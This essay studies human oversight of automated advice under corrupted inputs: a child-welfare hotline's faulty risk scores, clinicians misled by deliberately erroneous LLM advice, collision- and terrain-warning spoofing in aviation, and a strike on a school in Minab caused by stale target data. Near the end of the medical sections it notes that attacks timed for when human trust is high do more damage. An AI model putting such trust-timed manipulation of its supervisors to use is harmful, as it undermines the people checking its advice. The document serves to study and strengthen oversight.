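Call workers at the hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" screen-in, but a worker can still turn it down with a supervisor's approval.

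*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could treat a family with a long record as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores.

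The decisions matched the corrected scores, which the workers never saw, better than the scores on their screens. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Among the cases screened in, investigators accepted more than half of the underrated ones for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the workers' concern was often well founded.

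Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They followed the mandatory label, screening the case in, for 66 per cent of all cases that had it and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake. An override was only weak evidence of an error, because workers overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken labels and somewhat under 34 per cent of the correct ones. The need for a supervisor's approval, and perhaps fear of blame, may have discouraged overrides.

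These results do not show that anyone noticed the fault, because a worker who never looked at the score but listened carefully to the caller would also screen in more of the underrated cases. The workers did use the tool, though. Among cases with a corrected score high enough for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool arrived. They seem to have relied partly on the score and partly on the call and the county's records, which they could open themselves and which still held the correct information.

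People may also catch errors in one direction more easily than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments are less encouraging. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in JAMA led by Sarah Jabbour. The study asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases that included laboratory results and chest x-rays. They judged two cases without AI help and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased. Half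 the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seemed to reduce the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

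Without explanations, the model's biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as its standard predictions raised it. If clinicians reacted the same way whatever the share of biased predictions, this model would improve their accuracy only if fewer than about one prediction in five were biased. With explanations, the limit would be about one in three. However, the clinicians were judging written cases, with no patient to examine and no consequences for a mistake.

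Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

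Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If it did no harm on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

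But every doctor in the trial had some kind of AI advice, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from losing the help of good advice. The Michigan study's results can separate the two because its clinicians also worked without AI.

The largest drop comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

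| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the radiologists' deference was reasonable given what they had seen, although it looks like plain automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time, as this one was on the last 40 images, would get all of the first ten right only about 3 per cent of the time.

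Suppose a radiologist who is right 75 per cent of the time alone concludes that the system is right 95 per cent of the time, and suppose the two err independently. If the radiologist's estimate is correct, the system will be right in 86 per cent of the cases where they disagree and one of them is right. If the system is really right only 70 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 44 per cent, and the radiologist should keep their own reading. The radiologists may have erred by trusting a record that the researchers had arranged to mislead them, as a deceiver might.

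### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A supervisor can do badly by following advice too often, by following it too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues, whose criticism of the usual definition of appropriate reliance came up earlier, separate these losses. They start with the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and compare three scores:

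- The best possible score, from choosing the better answer in every case.
- The best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but picks the right cases.
- The participants' actual score.

The gap between the first two is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second and third is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

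*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, has the numbers needed to calculate both. In the study, 46 doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with the chance to change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with citations to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

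In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both. The table is based on the assumption that doctors who abandoned a right answer switched to the AI's answer.

| | Followed the AI | Did not follow the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| Only the doctor was right | 17 | 31 | 48 |

A perfect chooser would have got all 219 decisions right. The doctors followed the AI 127 times and got 141 right. If they had followed it the same number of times, but only when it was right, they would have got 175 right, counting the 127 in which they followed it and the 48 in which only the doctor was right. The reliance loss is 219 − 175 = 44 decisions, and the discrimination loss is 175 − 141 = 34.

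The reliance loss came from following the AI too rarely. The AI was right in 78 per cent of these cases, but the doctors followed it in only 58 per cent. Always following it would have given 171 right answers, 30 more than the doctors achieved. Over all 736 decisions, the AI alone was right in 87.5 per cent, about 5 percentage points more often than the doctors who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes a similar result in a randomised trial on patient care, where doctors using GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

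No real doctor could match the perfect chooser, who has hindsight. The calculation also counts every wrong answer equally, but Chanda and colleagues consider it more dangerous for a doctor to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one, although the patient gets a wrong answer either way.

If corruption spoiled about one in ten of the AI's right answers, and the doctors treated these new errors as they treated the old ones, they would do as well by sometimes resisting the AI's advice as by always following it. With more corruption, they would do better. Imperfect human review can therefore help when the data are corrupted, even if it leads to worse decisions when the data are clean.

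People can lose accuracy by following an AI too often or by following it on the wrong questions, and the remedy depends on which loss is larger. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

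### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

Explanations can make both good and bad advice more persuasive, even though they should help people tell the two apart. In the law-school study, explanations raised people's scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong.

Chanda and colleagues found the same with citations. They asked each doctor whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer.

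| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor was right and resisted the AI's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A doctor who saw a citation supporting the AI's answer usually switched to that answer, whether or not it was right. But such a citation was weak evidence. In cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right, doctors saw a supporting citation for 71 per cent of the AI's right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

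The 92 per cent in the last column is less impressive than it looks because the doctors were reluctant to accept any advice without a supporting citation. In those cases the AI was right 50 times and the doctors 25, yet they turned down most of its right answers. The effect of the citations is also uncertain, because the doctors judged the support themselves, and one already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously.

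In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations written to defend wrong answers. They showed 205 people questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. They cited the explanation about 65 per cent of the time.

| Main reason for the rating | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
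|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. People who used their own knowledge could tell them apart to some extent, but they used it in only about a fifth of the cases with wrong answers. People were also more sceptical of wrong answers when the questions were easy. The study measured how much people said they trusted the answers, not what they then decided, so the effect on decisions could be larger or smaller.

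Their finding fits Jabbour's view that explanations failed in the Michigan study because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A persuasive reason gives the supervisor nothing to check, so a list of the inputs might be more useful. If the hotline's screen had shown "previous welfare cases: 0", a worker could have compared this with the family's file. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but they warn that workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the files.

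A warning about the particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14. The trial did not test the benchmark score and the traffic-light signal separately.

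The traffic light worked because the researchers had corrupted ChatGPT's advice but not the description of the patient. A false laboratory result in that description would probably have misled all four models, and the light might have been green.

### Why did the call workers do better?

The clinicians in these experiments also had the patient's history, the test results or the mammogram itself, none of which the fault could affect. Independent information is therefore not enough by itself. The call workers' information may have been easier to use. A caller's description of an injured child, or a file full of earlier reports, clearly contradicts a low score. An x-ray often does not settle the diagnosis, which is why clinicians want a second opinion.

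*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check. The call workers also knew how to decide without the score, because they had been trained before the county introduced it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join after such a tool is introduced will learn to read the raw records as well as those workers did.

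These studies probably overstate how well a supervisor would detect falsified inputs, because the participants in each of them had accurate evidence of their own. Someone who falsifies a patient's record, by contrast, misleads the doctor as well as the AI.

More time helps if the supervisor has something to check. Fan and colleagues' 2025 review reports that people with longer to decide check suggestions more and are more accurate, while people facing tight deadlines tend to follow the AI. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and could consult other references, but the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

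Feedback on whether earlier advice proved right can teach people how often to rely on a system, but it is less likely to teach them when to rely on it. Someone who learns that a system is wrong a tenth of the time can adjust how often they follow it, but to reduce the discrimination loss they need to learn which kinds of case it gets wrong. Feedback is also often more complete for one choice than for the other. At the hotline, an investigation shows whether a screened-in case was serious, but the worker may never learn whether a case they turned down was serious.

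People learn from results how much to trust advice, and a manipulator can exploit this. In simulations of repeated decisions, Fan and colleagues found that frequent attacks were not always the most effective, because people who notice errors stop relying on the system. An attack made when trust was high did more damage with fewer changes to the data.

There is little evidence on how people respond to deliberate attacks. Fan and colleagues found nine papers that dealt meaningfully with the human side of adversarial attacks. Four concerned trust in AI, three concerned ethical and social implications, and two concerned human perception. They put none in their categories for effects on decisions or for systems with a person in the loop. They searched by keywords and similarity of wording, so they may have missed some papers.

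### Does it help to judge first?

A supervisor who sees the advice first may never form an independent opinion. A simple remedy is to ask for the supervisor's own answer beforehand, but this has had mixed results.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the case, while others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. Those who predicted first relied on the AI to a more suitable degree (lower reliance loss), but they were no better at recognising which of its predictions were wrong (slightly higher discrimination loss). *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses as both a first and a second opinion.

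Judging first has another advantage, which is that it exposes disagreement. In the skin-disease study the AI was wrong in 12.5 per cent of all decisions. When the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was wrong between 22 and 35 per cent of the time. When they agreed, it was wrong less than 9 per cent of the time. (The ranges arise because both were wrong in 44 decisions, and the published figures do not show how often they gave the same wrong answer.)

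A hospital could therefore send only the disagreements to a second doctor, who would review 30 to 36 per cent of the decisions, including at least half of the AI's errors. The first doctor would not have to work out who was right, which is the part people find hardest.

This works only if people make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. A busy doctor may enter a quick guess because the answer is about to appear, and if such guesses are often wrong, they create many disagreements that are not signs of corrupted advice. Deciding first also takes time that a pilot with a terrain alert does not have.

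### Can anyone watch a system that is nearly always right?

Many researchers doubt that people can supervise a reliable system, because attention drifts when errors are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential review of aviation, medicine and military systems, in which Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

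Leaving a reliable system's advice unchecked can be sensible. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong and each check takes five minutes, a supervisor will need about 83 hours of checking to find each error. When an ordinary error does less harm than losing those 83 hours of work, the supervisor should check less. This reasoning fails if someone is choosing when the errors happen.

The hotline is evidence against the pessimistic view, because its workers caught many errors in a tool that was usually right or nearly right. However, their job was to listen to callers and read files, not to monitor the tool, and the score was one more piece of information. People may be better at catching errors when their ordinary work makes them gather evidence than when their only task is to wait for a machine to fail.

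A supervisor who worries about corrupted inputs needs to know how often wrong advice misleads people in the cases where it could. Some clinical studies report low rates of harm as shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell in only 0.6 per cent of observations after they saw the AI's advice. In 0.2 per cent, they adopted a mistaken suggestion and did harm by it. The doctors in the skin-disease study gave up a right answer in the face of wrong advice in only 2.3 per cent of all decisions, but this was 35 per cent of the cases in which it could have happened.

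The experiments cannot settle the question because their advice was wrong far too often. About an eighth of the advice was wrong in the skin-disease study, 30 per cent for the later mammograms and half in the trials with deliberate errors. Researchers would need 100,000 decisions to observe 100 errors from a system that fails once in a thousand cases.

An employer can get round this by planting false recommendations in ordinary work, like the test requests suggested earlier for approval screens. If the employer reveals each one afterwards, staff also get the feedback that real errors rarely provide. Too many planted cases would teach staff to distrust good advice, as false alarms do with pilots. The cases also have to resemble real corruption. A false recommendation beside a true patient record tests only whether the doctor reads the record, so in some tests the employer should falsify the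 record too and check whether anyone seeks evidence from outside it.

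## Should the rule be fixed in advance or left to the operator?

People who judge a machine's advice case by case often follow it in the wrong cases. An organisation can avoid this by deciding beforehand when staff must follow the advice. An accident in 2002 shows why airlines have done so for collision warnings.

### Two crews, two rules

Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance, and reads the altitude each one reports. If a collision looks possible, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. When both aircraft have the system, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

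On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew got an advisory to climb and the Boeing's crew got one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs and descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but his crew kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

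The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller, because their operating manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS. The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had relied on either one. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had relied on the controller, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing, which had no instruction from him, would have stayed level.

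The International Civil Aviation Organization then tightened its rules. A crew must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts the controller's instructions, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The crew reports the advisory, and the controller stops trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The main exception is that a crew need not follow an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground also take priority over TCAS.

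### Why one crew's good judgement is not enough

Suppose each crew obeys its advisory 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The aircraft move in the same direction whenever exactly one crew obeys, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of encounters. If each crew obeys 99 per cent of the time, the figure is 2 per cent. In this example, a crew that expects the other to obey should obey too, even if it would prefer to go the other way.

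The operator did not need to commit to the trust-region rule in advance, because the action it recommended was already the best response to each report. With two crews, committing in advance matters because obeying is safest for one crew only if the other will also obey.

The newer system, ACAS X, gives crews a further reason to respond as expected. Engineers wrote the rules TCAS uses to select advisories, but an optimiser computed the rules for ACAS X. Its designers described each encounter by variables such as the difference in altitude, the climb rates and the time until closest approach. They assigned a very large penalty to a near-collision and much smaller ones to needless or reversed advisories. A computer then worked backwards from closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks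 up the stored results.

Those results depend on a model of how pilots respond, so the calculation is less accurate when a crew pauses to judge the advisory for itself. The results also depend on the other aircraft's estimated position. If that estimate is false, the system will recommend the best manoeuvre for the false position.

### Advisories about aircraft that are not there

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that researchers in a laboratory had used radio equipment to imitate aircraft that did not exist, which could trigger a TCAS resolution advisory. A separate weakness in some older equipment would let an attacker pose as a ground station and turn advisories off. The agency considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory, but had no fix for the false aircraft.

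On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington National Airport received collision alerts when no other aircraft was nearby. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing anti-drone equipment near the airport, even though the US Federal Aviation Administration had warned them about interference. An airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport a month earlier, killing 67 people, so a crew that assumed its alert was false would have been taking a serious risk.

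Spoofed satellite signals might also cause false collision advisories. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, warns that spoofing can cause errors in the functions that track other aircraft.

A pilot who obeys a false collision advisory usually just makes a short climb or descent through empty sky. By the earlier comparison of losses, obeying therefore makes sense even if many advisories are false. The case for obeying is weaker when the manoeuvre itself is dangerous, which is more common with terrain warnings.

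### How a false position becomes "pull up"

The map-based look-ahead mode of a terrain warning system takes its position directly from the satellite receiver, as IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025) explains. The terrain system may therefore be using a false position while the flight computer has a good one from inertial units and ground beacons.

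According to OPSGROUP, telling the flight computer to ignore GPS does not protect the terrain system, though many pilots believe it does. IFALPA warns that the effects may last until the aircraft's next flight, and recommends that crews record the problem so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground.

The same error can suppress a true warning, for example if a false position shows the aircraft over the sea when it is approaching a mountain.

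### What crews did

In April 2024, according to CANSO, a terrain alert sounded on an aircraft that was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet in clear weather, with permission to land. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without telling the controller first. The airport's published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet, so the aircraft climbed 4,500 feet higher than other traffic could have expected. No other aircraft was above it, and it later landed safely. In a longer account of what seems to be the same flight, CANSO puts the start of the climb at 3,000 feet and also describes a similar climb to 8,000 feet at another airport.

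Both crews overshot their target altitude, by 500 and 900 feet. OPSGROUP points out that pilots usually practise abandoning a landing close to the ground, and that false alerts now make them do it from unfamiliar heights such as 4,000 feet. A rule that requires an immediate climb works better if crews have practised that climb.

In June 2024, a crew at 37,000 feet responded to a terrain alert by climbing towards an oncoming aircraft at 38,000 feet. They reached 37,400 feet before a controller issued a warning and they descended, restoring the usual 1,000-foot gap. Three months earlier, Captain Carey had ignored a similar alert over Pakistan because no ground is that high. The crew that climbed may have been following a procedure with no exception for cruise altitude.

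They may also have lost their protection against the oncoming aircraft. CANSO warns that a false "pull up" can suppress a genuine TCAS advisory, because terrain warnings outrank traffic warnings. This ranking makes sense when both warnings are true, since a mountain can't move out of the way, but when the terrain warning is false, it gives priority to the system with corrupted inputs.

Obeying an instruction to pull up can be dangerous even when there is nothing nearby to hit. At cruise altitude an aircraft has little speed to spare, and some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed fell rapidly towards a stall when they pulled up. OPSGROUP says that applying manufacturers' policies strictly made this worse. A sudden climb can also injure passengers and cabin crew who are not wearing seat belts.

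### How common is the interference?

CANSO, citing OPSGROUP, reports that spoofing and jamming incidents rose from an average of 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day in August. OPSGROUP's own key findings describe a smaller rise, from 300 spoofed flights a day in the first half of the year to 1,500 that summer. Some of the difference may be because CANSO's figures include jamming, which blocks a signal without faking one.

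Newer counts suggest that the growth has slowed. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports 39.9 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. However, a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal, so this measure could miss some spoofing. Hunt's 2026 CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites a researcher's estimate that interference affects about 900 flights a day.

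Few of these incidents lead to a reported terrain warning. In one control region next to a conflict zone, CANSO counted 2,653 interference reports in 2024, of which 32 involved terrain warnings and nine involved climbs without permission. If all nine climbs followed terrain warnings, crews climbed without permission after 28 per cent of the reported warnings. But pilots told OPSGROUP that they have stopped reporting spoofing because they see it so often, so the true number of warnings is probably higher. Crews are also more likely to report a warning that led to a climb, which would make the 28 per cent too high.

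### What the official advice allows

EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, updated its advice on interference in July 2026. The update, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), recommends that crews check their position with aids that do not use satellites, compare satellite time with another clock, and listen closely to controllers near spoofing areas. It refers crews to their aircraft manufacturer's instructions for when they may disregard a terrain warning, rather than specifying this itself.

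Manufacturers and pilots' groups put most of the decisions before the emergency:

- Airbus divides its procedure by phase of flight, and includes guidance on unwarranted terrain warnings for aircraft inside an interference area.
- OPSGROUP suggests inhibiting the look-ahead mode at cruise altitude, but only "if procedure approved". It also advises crews to agree before departure how they will respond to an alert in cruise, an alert on approach, and a repeated alert on a second approach.
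- The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *GNSS Signal Integrity* suggests that airlines consider having crews switch off satellite navigation before they enter a known spoofing area.
- IFALPA advises crews to consider beforehand that a false warning may sound or that a real one may not.

Crews seem to have adopted practices that the written rules don't yet cover. A commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence the alarms. OPSGROUP found that some crews had invented their own procedures because they lacked guidance, and that others had argued in the cockpit about what to do, in some cases possibly close to the ground. A fixed rule is useful even when no other aircraft is involved, because the two pilots also have to act together.

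EASA's update includes a new radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", which a crew can use to report that it is climbing because of a warning based on satellite data. The controller can then alert nearby aircraft, which restores some of the coordination lost when a crew climbs unexpectedly. The crew can make the call without first deciding whether the warning is true.

### Knowing about the spoofing is not enough

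AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists time shifts, disagreement between positions and false terrain warnings as signs of interference. A crew that sees its clock jump by several hours has good evidence that someone is spoofing its GPS. But the jump doesn't show that a terrain warning is false, because there may still be high ground ahead.

Suppose a crew is descending in cloud and, before any alert, puts the chance of high ground ahead at 2 per cent. If spoofing has made the look-ahead mode equally likely to sound whether or not a mountain is there, an alert leaves the chance at 2 per cent. That could easily be high enough to justify a climb. The crew can safely decide not to climb only if other evidence shows the ground ahead is clear.

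Controllers can often supply that evidence. IATA recommends that they use a ground-based alarm that compares an aircraft's altitude, measured by air pressure, with the minimum safe altitude for the area. An alarm of this kind did not work for the area around Mount Salak.

Even the controllers' radar may not be completely independent of satellites. CANSO reports that in August 2024 every aircraft on one sector's radar screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two at the edge of the region disappeared from it. Engineers found that interference had affected three of the five radars because those radars relied on satellite clocks for the time. The engineers disconnected the satellite antennas and synchronised the radars with another clock.

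The controller also has to understand the problem. In December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight near Grozny told a controller that they had lost both GPS receivers and could not make a satellite-guided approach. According to CANSO, the controller replied that they should expect that type of approach. After the crew gave up on landing there, a missile struck the aircraft, and 38 people died in the crash. A researcher who spoke to Hunt did not consider the GPS interference the primary cause, but said it had kept the crew from landing where they were supposed to.

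### Fixed rules against discretion

A fixed rule saves time when a crew has only seconds to respond, and it prevents the crew from explaining away a warning they would rather not believe. The Sukhoi captain had a plausible theory that his database was faulty, and nothing in the cockpit forced him to test it. A rule to climb unless he could see that the ground was clear would have saved everyone on board if he had followed it promptly.

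The strongest argument for discretion is that crews often have information the warning system lacks, and no designer can foresee every such case. Carey knew he was above all terrain, and the crew in April 2024 had clear weather and might have been able to see the ground.

Discretion also makes a crew harder to exploit. If pilots must climb when a certain alarm sounds, anyone who knows this and can forge the alarm can make an aircraft climb. This worry is mainly theoretical so far, since OPSGROUP found no such attacks. But a rule designed for stray military signals might fail badly against an attacker who waited until another aircraft was overhead.

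A fixed rule is the better defence if its exceptions depend on evidence the attacker can't reach. Under such a rule, an attacker who wants the crew to climb at 37,000 feet would have to falsify the pressure altimeter as well as the GPS signal. Unpredictable crews would be a poor defence because they would confuse other pilots as well as the attacker.

### Which exceptions would be safe?

An exception should depend on a fact that the crew can check quickly and that the suspected corruption could not have produced. That fact should also show that the danger is absent, not just give a reason to doubt the alarm. The table applies these tests to possible exceptions to a pull-up order.

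| Reason for not climbing | Does it pass? |
|---|---|
| The pressure altimeter shows that the aircraft is above all terrain in the region | Yes, spoofing does not affect air pressure |
| The crew can clearly see that the ground ahead is clear | Yes, but not in cloud or darkness |
| A controller confirms that the aircraft is clear of terrain | Yes, if the radar is working and the answer comes in time |
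| The clock has jumped, so someone must be spoofing GPS | No, there may still be high ground ahead |
| The last three alerts on this route were false | No, the next one may be true |
| The captain suspects an error in the database | No, unless the crew has separate evidence that the ground is clear |

The exceptions that pass would have covered the climb at 37,000 feet. They would not have applied to the captain at Mount Salak, because cloud hid the ground and the controllers' terrain alarm was not working. No exception should apply to the basic alerts, because they rely on the radio altimeter and spoofing does not affect them.

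Every exception also adds a decision, and a long list would take more time to check than a crew has. Crews can shorten the list by settling some of these decisions before departure. For example, they can work out the height above which no terrain on the route could be a threat, so that in flight they only have to compare their altitude with that height.

### When false alarms teach crews to ignore true ones

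OPSGROUP reports that false terrain alerts are now so common that crews distrust them and react late. It fears that this distrust will spread to the basic alerts, which remain reliable. The FAA's guide on interference, which Hunt quotes, warns that pilots' trust in cockpit systems "can be difficult to regain."

None of these reports and expert opinions measures how often crews have ignored a true alert after hearing false ones. About 70 per cent of the nearly 2,000 people who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, but people worried about spoofing were probably more likely to respond. Ron Hay, president of IFALPA, told Hunt that "the true danger" was that false warnings were becoming normal, although he did not think passengers needed to worry. A captain at Finnair, where spoofing is a daily nuisance, said that pilots were used to it, which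 could mean that they handle it well or that they have stopped taking it seriously.

Well-chosen exceptions can help preserve trust. Suppose that in a year crews hear 900 look-ahead alerts at cruise altitude, all false, and 100 near the ground, of which ten are true. Overall, one alert in 100 is true. If crews inhibit the look-ahead mode at cruise altitude, they miss no real warnings, and one in ten of the alerts they still hear is true. Climbing may be the right response at either rate, but pilots who have heard 99 false alarms for every true one will probably respond more slowly.

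A crew that switches off a misleading alarm loses its real warnings too, so the rule must also specify when to turn it back on. The natural time is before the descent, when the aircraft may again be near high ground. However, the receiver may not have recovered by then. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. A crew should therefore compare the GPS position with a ground beacon before relying on the look-ahead mode again. If the two disagree, the crew has to plan an approach that keeps the aircraft clear of terrain without that mode.

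## Who must check the inputs, and who answers for the action?

A rule for a cockpit can just specify what the crew should do. A rule for a large organisation must also specify who makes sure the data are still correct, because one group collects them, another runs the software that uses them and a third approves the action. In February 2026, American forces bombed a school because their records still listed it as part of a military base, although several groups had reviewed the target.

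### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

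The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the two sharing a compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. American records did not reflect the change. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command, which ran the operation, created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

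The data were stale, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had manipulated them. Most of these accounts rely on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Central Command received a version of the report in April, but The Straits Times' sources said in October that the defence secretary's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. An article in The Atlantic on 22 November, which Al-Manar's *The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations* summarises, said that Congress and the public still had no explanation for the strike. (Al-Manar is the broadcaster of Hezbollah, an ally of Iran.)

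### How the correction got lost

In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the database planners use to develop targets. According to a letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times over the following years without updating the database.

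The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and has an automated replacement that is years late. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and should have shown a separate site. In that case, the outdated part was the label that described the site as military. A newer picture might not have helped a reviewer who had no reason to question the label.

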